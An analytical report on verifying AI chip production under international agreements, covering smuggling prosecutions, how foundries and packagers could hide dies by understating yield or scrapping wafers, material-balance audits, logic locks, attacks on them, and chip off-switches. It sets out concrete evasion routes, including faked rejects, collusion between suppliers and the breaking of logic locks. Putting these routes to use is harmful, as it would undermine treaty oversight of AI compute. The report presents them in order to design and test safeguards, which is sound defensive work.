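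In August 2025, Supermicro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a customer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. If each server was supposed to hold eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the count covered nearly 17,000 chips that were allegedly elsewhere. The number of servers was apparently correct, so a count alone would not have revealed the alleged diversion.

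The replicas do not fit neatly into the seven types because nobody was trying to sell them. They were meant to deceive an inspector, and in that respect they resemble unregistered AI chips more closely than anything else in these prosecutions does, but they did not increase the number of chips.

The clearest conviction is that of Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker who pleaded guilty to four counts in a plea agreement dated 12 November 2026. Prosecutors describe a recording from December 2025, the day before Commerce Department officials were due to inspect the servers, in which Sun and others loosen serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and swap them. They also allege that he posed as a law firm assistant and answered the inspectors' questions. The pleas establish his guilt on those four counts, but they do not necessarily confirm every detail of the indictment, and they prove nothing against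 Liaw, Chang or Shao. EconoTimes reports that the five cases have also produced other guilty pleas and judgments, and a ruling that excluded key evidence.

Other cases follow a similar pattern. Federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of helping smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

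Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that diversion was hard for his company to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". He has an interest in saying so, but the smuggling cases mostly support him about where the chips were diverted. The alleged smuggling took place after Nvidia's chips had gone into servers and the servers had gone to buyers.

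### Which types reach court

Nearly all the deception in these cases involved remarking or false papers, with the dummy servers as an unusual addition. The accounts mention no cloned AI chips, rejects sold as good chips, or used chips sold as new. None of the cases reviewed here shows a foundry or packager making AI chips that it did not count. Two cases involve foundries, TSMC and GlobalFoundries, but those investigations concern who received the silicon, and neither company is accused of hiding output.

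Prosecutions and investigations are a poor guide to how common each method is, because investigators find diversion that leaves documents and shipments to trace. Smuggling a server requires an invoice, a freight booking and a customs declaration, and contradictions between them can expose it. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, when Commerce Department staff monitoring chip sales noticed suspicious activity, and later included a request for Nvidia's sales records and a visit to Megaspeed in Singapore. If an employee of a packaging plant sold extra chips to a data centre in the same country, there might be no export and no false declaration to find.

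Prosecutors might also have no suitable charge. The American cases rest mainly on export law, and failing to register an AI chip is not yet an offence because no comprehensive registry exists.

The Sophgo case came to light because Huawei put the dies into a product that an outside laboratory could obtain and open. According to Moolenaar, Huawei had been getting the dies since 2023, but TechInsights did not find one until October 2024. The laboratory would not have had that opportunity with an organisation that kept its chips inside its own data centre.

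## How many extra chips a factory's records could hide

An investigator could look for extra chips in the factories' accounts, even if no laboratory ever opens a chip. Checking how many wafers a foundry started is fairly easy, because it buys the blank wafers from outside suppliers, but checking how many of the dies on them were faulty is much harder. A foundry that wanted extra chips would therefore do better to process exactly the number of wafers its customer ordered and overstate the number of faulty dies.

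### Dies per wafer and yield

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where N is the number of dies, d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The die in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, measures 814 mm². On a standard 300 mm wafer the first term comes to 86.8 and the second to 23.4, which leaves 63 whole dies. A foundry could hardly lie about this number, since anyone with one of its wafers could count them.

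Engineers often estimate yield with the negative binomial model, which the US chip industry adopted for its 1997 technology roadmap, according to Semiconductor Digest:

Y = (1 + AD₀/α)^(−α)

Here Y is the share of dies with no fatal defect, A is the area of a die in square centimetres, D₀ is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and α is the cluster factor. A low α means defects tend to bunch together, which raises yield because five defects on one die ruin only that die. UMBC's *Economics*, a set of lecture notes on chip testing, shows a wafer with 22 dies. Scattered defects leave 12 of them working, a yield of 55 per cent, while clustered defects leave 17, or 77 per cent.

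An auditor could use this model to check a foundry's figures, but only roughly. For an 814 mm² die made on a process with 0.0465 fatal defects per square centimetre, the model predicts a yield of 70 per cent if α is 3, 70.7 per cent if α is 2, and 68.5 per cent if the defects don't cluster at all. Two honest auditors could therefore agree on the defect density and still differ by about two percentage points on the yield. If α is 3, a foundry that reported a yield of 68 per cent instead of 70 would be implying about 36 fatal defects per wafer instead of 33.

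Whether a die counts as "good" also depends on the performance limits used in testing. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* describes parametric yield, the share of dies that meet all their performance specifications, whether or not they have a physical defect. A die with no defects can still run too slowly. A foundry could therefore create extra rejects by testing to a slightly stricter limit than the customer asked for, and its records would accurately show those dies failing the limit it used.

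### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. Foundries treat their real yields as trade secrets, and 10,000 wafers a month would be a very large run for a single chip. In both columns the true yield is 70 per cent and the foundry reports 68 per cent.

| | One die per chip | Two dies per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 814 mm² | 850 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 63 | 60 |
| Dies printed in a month | 630,000 | 600,000 |
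| Good dies (70 per cent) | 441,000 | 420,000 |
| Good dies reported (68 per cent) | 428,400 | 408,000 |
| Hidden dies | 12,600 | 12,000 |
| Extra chips | 12,600 | 6,000 |
| HBM stacks in each chip | 5 | 8 |
| HBM stacks needed for the extra chips | 63,000 | 48,000 |

The first column is modelled on the H100. The second is modelled on newer Nvidia chips such as Rubin, which join two very large dies in one package with eight stacks of memory. The 850 mm² die size is an assumption, taken from Epoch AI's estimate of the largest die a factory can make. The same false records could hide only half as many two-die chips, although each is much more powerful.

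In both cases the hidden dies come to about 3 per cent of reported output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Three per cent of that would be roughly 45,000 to 60,000 chips.

A month's worth of hidden chips could matter a great deal. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any AI training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The threshold is 16 partly because that many H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, 12,600 H100s would reach that total in less than a day.

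A foundry could get the same number of dies without lying about yield. WikiChip's *Yield* defines yield by the dies on "yielding wafers", which excludes wafers that break or that the foundry scraps whole. If the foundry falsely reported 286 wafers, under 3 per cent of the month's total, as broken, it would have about 12,600 good dies and could truthfully report the yield on the remaining wafers.

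### The second chance at the packager

The foundry's hidden dies still need 63,000 stacks of memory, which are hard to buy unnoticed because three companies make nearly all of them. A dishonest packager could hide extra chips more easily.

Packaging also has a yield, because some chips fail when a die cracks, a connection doesn't form or a memory stack is bad. Suppose the packager receives 425,000 good dies and the 2,125,000 memory stacks they need. It successfully assembles 99 per cent of the chips but reports 97 per cent. It now has 8,500 working chips that its records list as failures, each with five stacks of memory. Nobody had to buy that memory secretly, because the packager wrote off the 42,500 good stacks along with the chips.

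Together, the two lies would hide up to 21,100 extra chips, about 5 per cent of the packager's reported output. Each lie misstates a figure by only two percentage points, which a customer might attribute to an ordinary bad month.

The packager could also help the foundry directly by claiming that 3 per cent of the memory stacks arrived faulty, which would leave it enough stacks for all 12,600 of the foundry's hidden dies. The memory makers would probably want faulty stacks back before giving a refund, so the packager might have to pay for the stacks itself, a small cost for a state that wanted the chips.

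### A material balance

To account for AI chips in the way that inspectors account for nuclear material, an auditor would need three balances:

1. **At the foundry:** wafers started × dies per wafer = good dies shipped + rejected dies + samples + dies added to stock.
2. **At the packager:** dies received = dies in finished chips shipped + dies scrapped + samples + dies added to stock.
3. **For memory:** HBM stacks received = stacks in finished chips shipped + stacks scrapped or returned + samples + stacks added to stock.

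Dies on scrapped wafers count as rejected. Stock includes unfinished work because a wafer started in one month usually comes out in another. An auditor who ignored unfinished work and compared the wafers started in a month with the dies finished that month would find differences even at an honest foundry.

Here is the foundry's balance for the one-die example, with plausible figures for samples and stock.

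| | What the foundry reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies sent to the packager | 425,000 | 425,000 |
| Good dies added to stock | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Samples kept for testing | 400 | 400 |
| Rejected dies | 201,600 | 189,000 |
| Good dies kept off the books | 0 | 12,600 |
| Total | 630,000 | 630,000 |

Both columns add up and the packager's receipts match, so checking the totals and receipts cannot reveal the fraud. The count of rejected dies is the only false entry that an inspector could check against something physical. The foundry claims to have 201,600 rejected dies, but the bins hold only 189,000 if it has already removed the good dies.

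A more careful foundry would leave the 12,600 good dies in the bins until the inspector had counted them, so that the count was correct, and then take them out before anyone destroyed the scrap. To catch this, the inspector would have to retest some of the rejects. About one in 16 would work, so a random sample of 50 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one good die (1 − (1 − 1/16)^50 ≈ 0.96). One working die would not prove that the foundry was cheating, because normal testing sometimes rejects good dies, but 30 in a sample of 500 would be difficult to explain that way.

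Checking the yield itself would take far more work. If dies failed independently, an inspector would have to retest every die on about 73 randomly chosen wafers, or some 4,600 dies, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that a reported yield of 68 per cent was really 70, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest foundry. Because defects cluster, the real number would be higher. Retesting the scrap takes less work because the good dies falsely reported as rejects make up 6 per cent of the reported rejects but only 2 per cent of all dies.

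The next table sets out what each count can and cannot reveal.

| Count | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers bought, against wafers started | A secret production run | A false yield on declared wafers |
| Rejected dies, counted and retested | Good dies reported as rejects | Rejects swapped for junk, or taken out after the check |
| Samples and stock | Samples that never came back | Dies borrowed from another site on the day of the count |
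| Memory makers' sales, against packagers' receipts | Memory delivered secretly | A memory maker that hides its own output |
| HBM received, against HBM in finished chips | Memory used in unreported chips | Good stacks written off as faulty |
| Packages shipped, against the registry | Finished chips that left through the normal route without being registered | Chips that left by another route |

Most of these gaps involve scrap. A foundry could refill its bins with bad dies from an old batch, or show the inspector the same bin twice. It could send the rejects to a contractor who certifies their destruction and then sells them. The rejects therefore have to stay in the count until someone trustworthy has watched them being crushed or melted.

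Collusion is a more serious problem. The memory count works because the foundry and the memory maker are separate companies with separate books. But the memory maker could hide the 63,000 stacks by misreporting its own yield, since they are only about 3 per cent of what the declared chips need. If the foundry, the packager and the memory maker each falsified just a few per cent of their output, their books would agree. Today that would take cooperation between companies in Taiwan and in South Korea or the United States, whose governments have different interests. A government with all three kinds of company in its own country could order them to do it.

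### What the treaty proposals would count

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Under Article VI, monitoring would cover the production of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, so inspectors would have access to every stage in the three balances above. But the article leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written, and it also leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex. The treaty counts broken chips as working until their certified destruction. If that rule covers dies that failed their first test, the foundry has to account for all 630,000 dies. Otherwise, the foundry can still hide good dies among the rejects.

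Article VI would also let the treaty's governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. A limit on reported chips would reward a foundry for understating its yield, since it could then make more chips than the limit allowed. A limit on wafers would avoid this, and wafers are easier to count.

The most detailed scheme for counting is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Mauricio Baker, who describes it as a demonstration of what would be possible and not as a recommendation. To catch a factory that under-reports its production, he suggests three measures:

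- instruments on the chipmaking machines, or on their power supply, to track how much they produce;
- monitoring of what the factory buys, to find undeclared purchases of materials;
- permanent checks at the factory's exits, to find undeclared shipments.

The first two would work well against secret wafers but would do little about a falsely reported yield, because the foundry would have run the declared number of wafers and bought the materials for them. Only the checks at the exits could catch the dies themselves, and dies are small. At the usual wafer thickness of just under 0.8 mm, 12,600 H100 dies would weigh about 19 kilograms and take up about eight litres before packing.

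The precedent for exit checks is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant, but only vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Dies are much smaller, so checks for them would have to cover every bag and coat pocket.

Baker also considers false reports of destruction. He suggests that inspectors watch chips being destroyed, with cameras running when no inspector is there, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete. Storage would not work for a new die that the foundry has wrongly called a reject, because it is as valuable as the dies sold to customers. Inspectors could fairly easily extend his methods for watching destruction to rejected dies. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear material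 and equipment, and inspectors could seal bins of rejects in much the same way.

Baker tentatively judged his system highly reliable because it has at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to gather many chips at a secret location. That may be true of the system as a whole, but if a factory reports a false yield, most of the layers that apply take effect after the chips have left the factory, when inspectors and intelligence agencies would be looking for the data centre.

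Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is more optimistic about the foundry, suggesting that continuous video of key machines could make it relatively straightforward to establish how many advanced AI chips the world produces. It is more concerned about the later steps. Packaging plants are less concentrated than foundries, so the wafers, and later the dies, would need secure transport at each step. The last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing, but this rule works only for dies recorded as good, because nobody reports a missing reject.

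*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from an Oxford University group, treats supply-chain checks as important for many of the agreements it studies, but it concentrates on data centres and explicitly leaves the details of those checks to other researchers. It also discusses the identifiers that a registry needs, and suggests that if inspectors update the registry only occasionally and in person, the identifier could be as simple as a patch of glitter glued to the chip and photographed. Glitter might also help with scrap, because an inspector who had marked a bin of rejects could tell whether the same dies came back for destruction.

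*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry that would take its production volumes from the companies themselves, as the reports under the US foundry due diligence rule do, so a false yield figure would go directly into the registry.

People may be a better source of evidence than instruments. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and financial audits to check a company's cash flows for inconsistencies. One expert they interviewed, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's masks because it needs several layers of approval. Reporting a false yield doesn't require changing the masks, so fewer people might have to know. But people would still have to alter the test results, remove the dies, package them and find the memory, and any of them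 could reveal the scheme.

All of this would be expensive at each site, but there are few sites. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, says the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Even if packagers and memory plants were included, an inspection agency could probably afford to station inspectors permanently at every site, as the US government does with two inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant. The larger cost could be lost production. Baker estimated that inspections would cost about as much, relative to the world economy, as nuclear inspections do, but he assumed that inspectors could check a factory's output without stopping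 its machines.

### Secret factories, old chips and trade secrets

Counting chips at declared factories can't catch cheating that happens elsewhere, and states that cheated on nuclear safeguards seem to have avoided the places where inspectors were counting. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to. But the older form of those safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and the agency learned of most of those from national intelligence services.

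Baker would look for secret chip factories using satellites, equipment suppliers' sales records, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. A stronger reason to worry less about secret factories is that advanced ones are so hard to build. A state that wanted a few thousand unregistered chips would find it much easier to lie about yield at a factory it already had. Declared chip factories may therefore need closer attention than declared nuclear plants, at least until more countries can make chipmaking machines.

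Chips made before the counting began are a bigger gap. Researchers have not traced 4.5 million chips to a named owner, and the foundry in the example would need almost 30 years to hide that many. A state could hold back some old chips before a treaty took effect, and no factory balance would reveal it.

The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and move them into monitored facilities. According to the proposal, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. It is uncertain whether sites with 1,000 would be, and groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The proposal also argues that the problem should shrink, because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years. That argument is weaker under the treaty than it would be today, because chips become obsolete mainly when better ones replace them,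 and a treaty that limited new production would keep the old ones valuable for longer.

The third objection is that foundries and governments would not want inspectors to know these numbers. Competitors would like to know a foundry's yield because it shows how good the process is and roughly what each die costs. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector walking through a data centre would learn little beyond the layout and the equipment, which is what the inspector came to check. At a foundry, however, the inspector would have to check the same numbers that the foundry wants to keep secret.

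Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this kind of conflict can escalate. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other side is then less sure that the state is complying, and its politicians demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Daley's example is the monitoring of AI training, but the argument also applies to factories.

One reply is for inspectors to do the arithmetic inside the plant, leave the figures there, and report only whether they balanced. Daley asks for something similar, with tests of how much an outsider could learn from many such answers combined. This could work reasonably well for yield, because a treaty body needs to know only that every die was accounted for, not whether the yield was 68 or 70 per cent. Designers could also avoid the question by making each chip unusable until someone outside the factory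 unlocks it.

Even then, the records would never balance exactly. Dies break, machines miscount, and some wafers are always partway through production. Governments would have to agree on how large a gap to tolerate, and Daley's history of the nuclear test ban suggests that they would not settle it on technical grounds. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither number was based on seismology. In the one-die example, a tolerance of 1 per cent of reported output would let about 4,300 chips a month, or more than 51,000 a year, disappear without anyone having to explain it.

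## Whether chips can be made to count themselves

Gaps in a factory's accounts would matter much less if the missing dies did not work. Engineers have pursued this idea since at least 2001 under the name hardware metering, a set of methods that let someone outside the factory identify or unlock each chip made from a design, and so count the chips. Passive metering is the database check described earlier, in which a chip is suspect if its identity is not on record. An unreported chip still works normally, and somebody has to examine it to discover that it is unreported. Active metering keeps each chip locked until the design house supplies a key, so an unreported chip should never work.

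### Giving every chip an identity

The simplest way to identify a chip is by a serial number, but an overproducer could copy one from a lawful chip. Tehranipoor (2018) warns in *Hardware Metering*, a set of lecture slides, that nobody is likely to find two chips with the same number among millions.

The chance of detecting copied numbers depends on how many chips someone checks. Suppose a million lawful chips are in use, along with 1,000 extra ones that each carry a lawful chip's number. An investigator who reads 1,000 chips at random has about one chance in 1,000 of finding a matching pair. One who reads a tenth of all the chips should find about ten pairs. Copied numbers are therefore fairly unlikely to be detected on the open market, where investigators buy a few samples, and much more likely to be detected under a treaty whose inspectors read every chip in the large data centres.

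A physically unclonable function, or PUF, makes a chip's identity much harder to copy by basing it on the small differences between chips made from the same masks. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes a common version based on SRAM, a fast memory found in most processors. When the memory powers up, tiny mismatches between the transistors in each cell determine whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, so the pattern can serve as a fingerprint that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce in another chip.

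Heat, voltage changes and ageing flip a few of the fingerprint's bits. One prototype in Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi's survey had a reproducibility of about 0.99 and a uniqueness of about 0.50, which means roughly that a device repeats 99 of every 100 bits, while two different devices disagree on half of them. Telling chips apart would then be easy, because a typical reading of a 256-bit fingerprint would have two or three wrong bits, compared with about 128 if it came from another chip. Using the fingerprint as a secret key is harder. Every bit must be right, which would happen in only about 8 per cent of readings, so the designer has to add error correction. The prototype used organic transistors, so its figures are only a rough guide to what a large AI chip could achieve.

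A PUF prevents a foundry from copying a chip's identity, but it doesn't make the foundry report every chip it makes. In the last section's example, a foundry made 441,000 good dies and reported 428,400. If it sent the design house fingerprints for only the dies it reported, the other 12,600 would work but be missing from the database. Tehranipoor notes that the design house can detect such a chip only if it gets hold of the chip. A chip in a secret data centre might never reach anyone who would check.

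### Early locks and the yield problem

Active metering tries to solve this by making unreported chips useless. In a 2008 scheme called EPIC, the designer adds gates that corrupt the circuit's logic unless the right key is present. When a chip first powers up, it generates its own public and private keys and burns them into fuses. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who returns the unlocking key encrypted so that only that chip can use it.

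EPIC works well against a clone made from a stolen layout, because the copy includes the lock and the cloner cannot get keys. A cloner who redesigned the chip might leave the lock out, and copying an advanced AI chip for a different foundry would probably require a redesign.

Locking works badly against overproduction. Rahman, Forte and colleagues explain in *CSST* (2014) that under EPIC and similar schemes, the factory has to unlock chips before it can test them. The design house in the example would have to supply keys for all 630,000 dies, good and bad. The foundry could then test them, report 428,400 good ones and keep another 12,600 good ones, already unlocked. The lock would make secret wafers useless, but it wouldn't stop the foundry from underreporting its yield.

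Other early locks have the same weakness. Some add extra internal states, and the chip starts up in one of them and stays there until it receives the right sequence of inputs. Others place programmable barriers between the chip's inputs and outputs, and these barriers take about five times as much area as EPIC's gates. Tehranipoor rates all of these as effective against clones but not against overproduced or out-of-specification chips.

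### Secure Split Test

Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, proposed having the factory test chips while they are still locked. The factory runs the tests, but only the design house can interpret the results. In the original version, the foundry had to send a number from each die to the design house and wait for a test key before testing that die, and the packager had to do the same. For the example's foundry, that would mean 630,000 separate exchanges. Rahman and colleagues' improved version sends the results in batches:

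1. Each new die generates a random number and stores it permanently. The number locks the die and scrambles its test results. The die reveals the number only in encrypted form, which the design house can read and the foundry cannot.
2. The foundry tests all the dies and sends the design house their identifiers, encrypted numbers and scrambled results.
3. The design house decrypts each number, works out what a fault-free die with that number should have produced, and tells the foundry which dies passed.
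4. The foundry sends the wafers to the packager, which cuts them up and packages the passing dies.
5. The design house sends the packager a new random number that changes the scrambling, so the packager cannot simply resend the foundry's results.
6. The packager tests the finished chips and sends back the new results.
7. The design house checks them and sends a different unlocking key for each chip that passed, up to the number it ordered.
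8. The packager writes each key permanently into its chip, which then works normally.

To lock the chip, the designer inserts extra gates into the circuit, each of which either passes a signal unchanged or flips it. The die splits its random number into parts, and two of them, T₁ and T₂, control these gates. All the gates pass their signals unchanged only if the stored key K equals T₁ ⊕ T₂, where ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. If T₁ is 1011 and T₂ is 0110, the key is 1101. Another die with 0010 and 0111 needs 0101, so the first die's key will not unlock it. Real keys would be much longer, and Rahman and colleagues based their estimates of chip area on 1,024 bits.

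A foundry would gain nothing by lying about its yield under this scheme, because the design house calculates the yield itself. If the foundry spoiled the results from 12,600 good dies, the design house would count them as failures and send no keys. Dies from secret extra wafers wouldn't receive keys either, and reporting them would reveal that they existed.

Some opportunities to cheat remain after the last step. A packager could unlock a chip, claim that it broke in handling and ask for a replacement. But the design house would have a record of the key it issued, so the supposedly broken chip would stay in the count until someone proved it had been destroyed.

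Rahman and colleagues tested the scheme by simulating 40 chips for each of two standard circuits. They measured what share of the bits in the scrambled results differed from the true ones. The ideal is 50 per cent, because results that are half wrong give the foundry the least help in guessing the right ones. With the fewest scrambling gates they tried, the original version reached 9 to 10 per cent and the improved one 29 to 44 per cent. With more gates, the improved version reached 50 per cent. For a design with 10 million gates, they estimated that the extra circuitry would take up between 0.02 and 1.6 per cent of the chip's area. They expected testing to be much faster than in the original version but gave no figure in hours. An H100 has around 2,000 times as many transistors as such a design, so these estimates are a weak guide to the area and testing time the scheme would need on an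 AI chip.

### Chips that pass some tests but not others

Secure Split Test is weaker against out-of-specification chips. A locked chip can go through structural tests, which look for broken gates and connections, but the factory has to unlock it to measure its speed. A foundry could therefore still sell slow chips as fast ones. Tehranipoor suggests adding sensors that would let the design house check speed and similar properties during the test.

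*An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes unlocking the chip temporarily instead. The test keys depend on a fingerprint from a circuit that ages quickly. While the fingerprint lasts, the foundry can run every kind of test, and the chip encodes the results so that the foundry cannot convincingly alter them. The design house then sends permanent keys for the chips that passed. The others stop working once their fingerprints have changed.

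Zhang and colleagues implemented this on several benchmark designs in a 32-nanometre process. The additions took up 1.0 to 2.3 per cent of the chip area and increased power use during testing by 1.0 to 1.9 per cent. The foundry and design house had to exchange extra data equal to 0.08 to 0.38 per cent of the structural test data. In a simulation of 100 of the ageing circuits at 25 °C, 95 per cent of the fingerprints expired after two to three months and all expired within four.

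Two months may be too long for an AI chip. Under the last section's assumptions, 12,600 hidden H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit on a training run in less than a day. Designers can shorten the period, and data-centre heat would probably age the circuit faster than in the simulation, but the period must still be long enough for the factory to finish testing.

The table compares the methods, assuming that the design house is honest and nobody breaks the lock.

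| Method | Overproduced chips | Out-of-specification chips | Cloned chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored serial number | Weak, because the foundry can repeat a number | Helps only if the database lists the chip as a reject | Weak, because a cloner can copy a number |
| PUF and database | Detects them if someone examines the chip | Helps only if the database lists the chip as a reject | Detects them if someone examines the chip |
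| EPIC and other early locks | Fails if the foundry understates its yield | No help | Stops copies that include the lock |
| Secure Split Test | Stops them | Stops broken chips, but not all slow ones | Stops copies that include the lock |
| Zhang and colleagues' wrapper | Stops them once the test keys expire | Stops them once the test keys expire | Stops copies that include the lock |

### Research on breaking the locks

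The locks in this table are less secure than they might appear. Most depend on logic locking, in which added gates make the circuit compute wrongly without the right key. In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed that automated reasoning software could recover the keys to most logic locks proposed by then. They assumed the attacker had the circuit's netlist and a working chip. An overproducing foundry could easily have both, since it has the layout and makes chips that the design house later unlocks.

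Researchers responded with locks designed to make that kind of search impractically slow. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) cites SARLock, from 2016, and a 2017 lock whose designers called it provably secure. By 2019 other researchers had found ways around many of the new locks, and some of these attacks did not require the key. Later attacks and defences used machine learning. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (2025) cites several examples, along with a defence paper titled "Logic encryption: This time for real". *K-Gate Lock* (2025) uses several keys instead of one.

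By 2026 the most promising locks were those built on established ciphers. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) tested recent locks on a server with 32 processors and a time limit of three days. Existing attacks needed little computing to break the locks that did not use cryptography. The paper's own lock, which uses a cipher, withstood the standard attacks for the full three days.

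That result is encouraging, but three days on one server is a modest test for a lock meant to stop a state, which could spend months attacking it. Past locks also looked sound until someone devised a new kind of attack. A regulator should probably treat logic locking as a way to make overproduction harder and more expensive, and keep checking the factory's scrap and memory.

### When the design house is the evader

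None of these locks helps if the design house colludes with the foundry, because the design house can open them. Secure Split Test gives the design house an exact count of the working chips, but it cannot make the design house share that count with a regulator.

A regulator could hold the keys instead. In Secure Split Test, though, the key holder has to know what results a fault-free chip should produce, and design houses would not want to reveal that much about their designs. Zhang and colleagues' scheme could avoid this problem. They developed it for companies that license ready-made blocks to chip designers and want to know how many copies the designers make. The block's owner and the chip's designer each have a lock on the same chip. The designer checks the test results, and the block's owner supplies keys for the agreed number of chips. A regulator could take the block owner's role by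 requiring a small locked block in every AI chip. It could then count the chips it unlocked without seeing how they performed.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes something similar on a much larger scale. Thousands of small security blocks would sit throughout an AI chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation. When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero and prevents its part of the chip from working. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the party that authorises the chip's use. That party signs the number and returns it as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the owner needs another licence.

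Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100. The public key for checking signatures would be part of the circuit, so any extra chip from the same masks would also need licences. The chip would not need to store a secret that someone could extract, which avoids one weakness of logic locking. However, nobody could replace the built-in key or signature method if it turned out to be weak. Petrie therefore recommends several kinds of block, some of which would not depend on the main method.

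Petrie designed the blocks to control how people use chips, and the main version is less suited to counting chips because a random number doesn't show which chip it came from. An alternative version gives each block a permanent number and a counter, which would let the key holder see how many different chips were in use. Petrie calculates that about 2,000 bits of permanent memory per block would be enough for daily licences over five years.

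Petrie leaves open who should hold the signing key, but suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. He also recommends dividing control so that several independent parties must cooperate to issue a licence. The next table shows what different arrangements could achieve if every chip had a sound lock.

| Who can unlock chips | A foundry cheating alone | A foundry and design house colluding | A government helping both of them |
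|---|---|---|---|
| The design house | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| A national regulator | Stops it | Stops it, if the regulator is honest | Does not stop it |
| Several governments together | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, unless enough of the others agree |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals that would require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. If five governments all had to agree, any one could stop every new chip from working. If three of the five were enough, no government could block or unlock chips alone, but three allies could unlock as many as they liked. According to the paper, many states would probably reject any arrangement that gives one party the power to switch off their chips.

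A permanent key, like the one in Secure Split Test, might meet less resistance. The governments would count each chip once, when they unlocked it, and would have no power to disable it later. But a permanent key would not help if an owner falsely reported a chip as destroyed, because the chip would already be unlocked. Repeated licences would solve this problem, since the owner would have to ask for a new licence to keep using the chip.

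A shared database could limit the design house's control over the records. *ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes a ledger that a consortium of organisations would keep jointly. It would record each chip's identity, owner and stage in the supply chain, and could also store an encrypted unlocking key. Each record takes 714 bytes, so 20 million would need only about 14 gigabytes. The consortium's computers would have to agree on every change, so a design house could not secretly delete a chip's record. It could still decline to add one, because the first record of a chip comes from its owner, and an owner who already has the key can use the chip without telling anyone.

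Leaving out the lock would defeat all of these arrangements. A colluding design house could order a second set of masks for a version of the chip that needed no key, and never register the chips made with them. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. That should catch an altered chip among the declared ones, but to find undeclared chips, inspectors would also have to check which masks the foundry used.

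Even so, a second set of masks is harder to hide than a falsely reported yield, and the foundry would have to run separate wafers to use it. The lock would therefore force a dishonest foundry into the kind of cheating that wafer counts and whistleblowers are most likely to expose.

### How close this is to production

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026. It classed chip registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no basic research. It judged off-switches like Petrie's technically plausible but still needing research and development, and found no prototype of a system requiring several parties to approve a training run. It also cited a researcher who thought PUFs might identify AI chips securely but wanted more work on their security and feasibility. It identified no AI chip in production that stays locked until a regulator has counted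 it.

Some of the necessary parts are already on the market. The manufacturer fuses cryptographic keys into Nvidia's H100, which let the chip prove its identity to another computer. This could support a form of passive metering. Intel On Demand, a commercial product, unlocks extra features on Intel processors. RAND has proposed a similar scheme that would reduce an AI chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence ran out. The chip's own designer controls the mechanism in both existing products, so neither would help if the designer were the evader.

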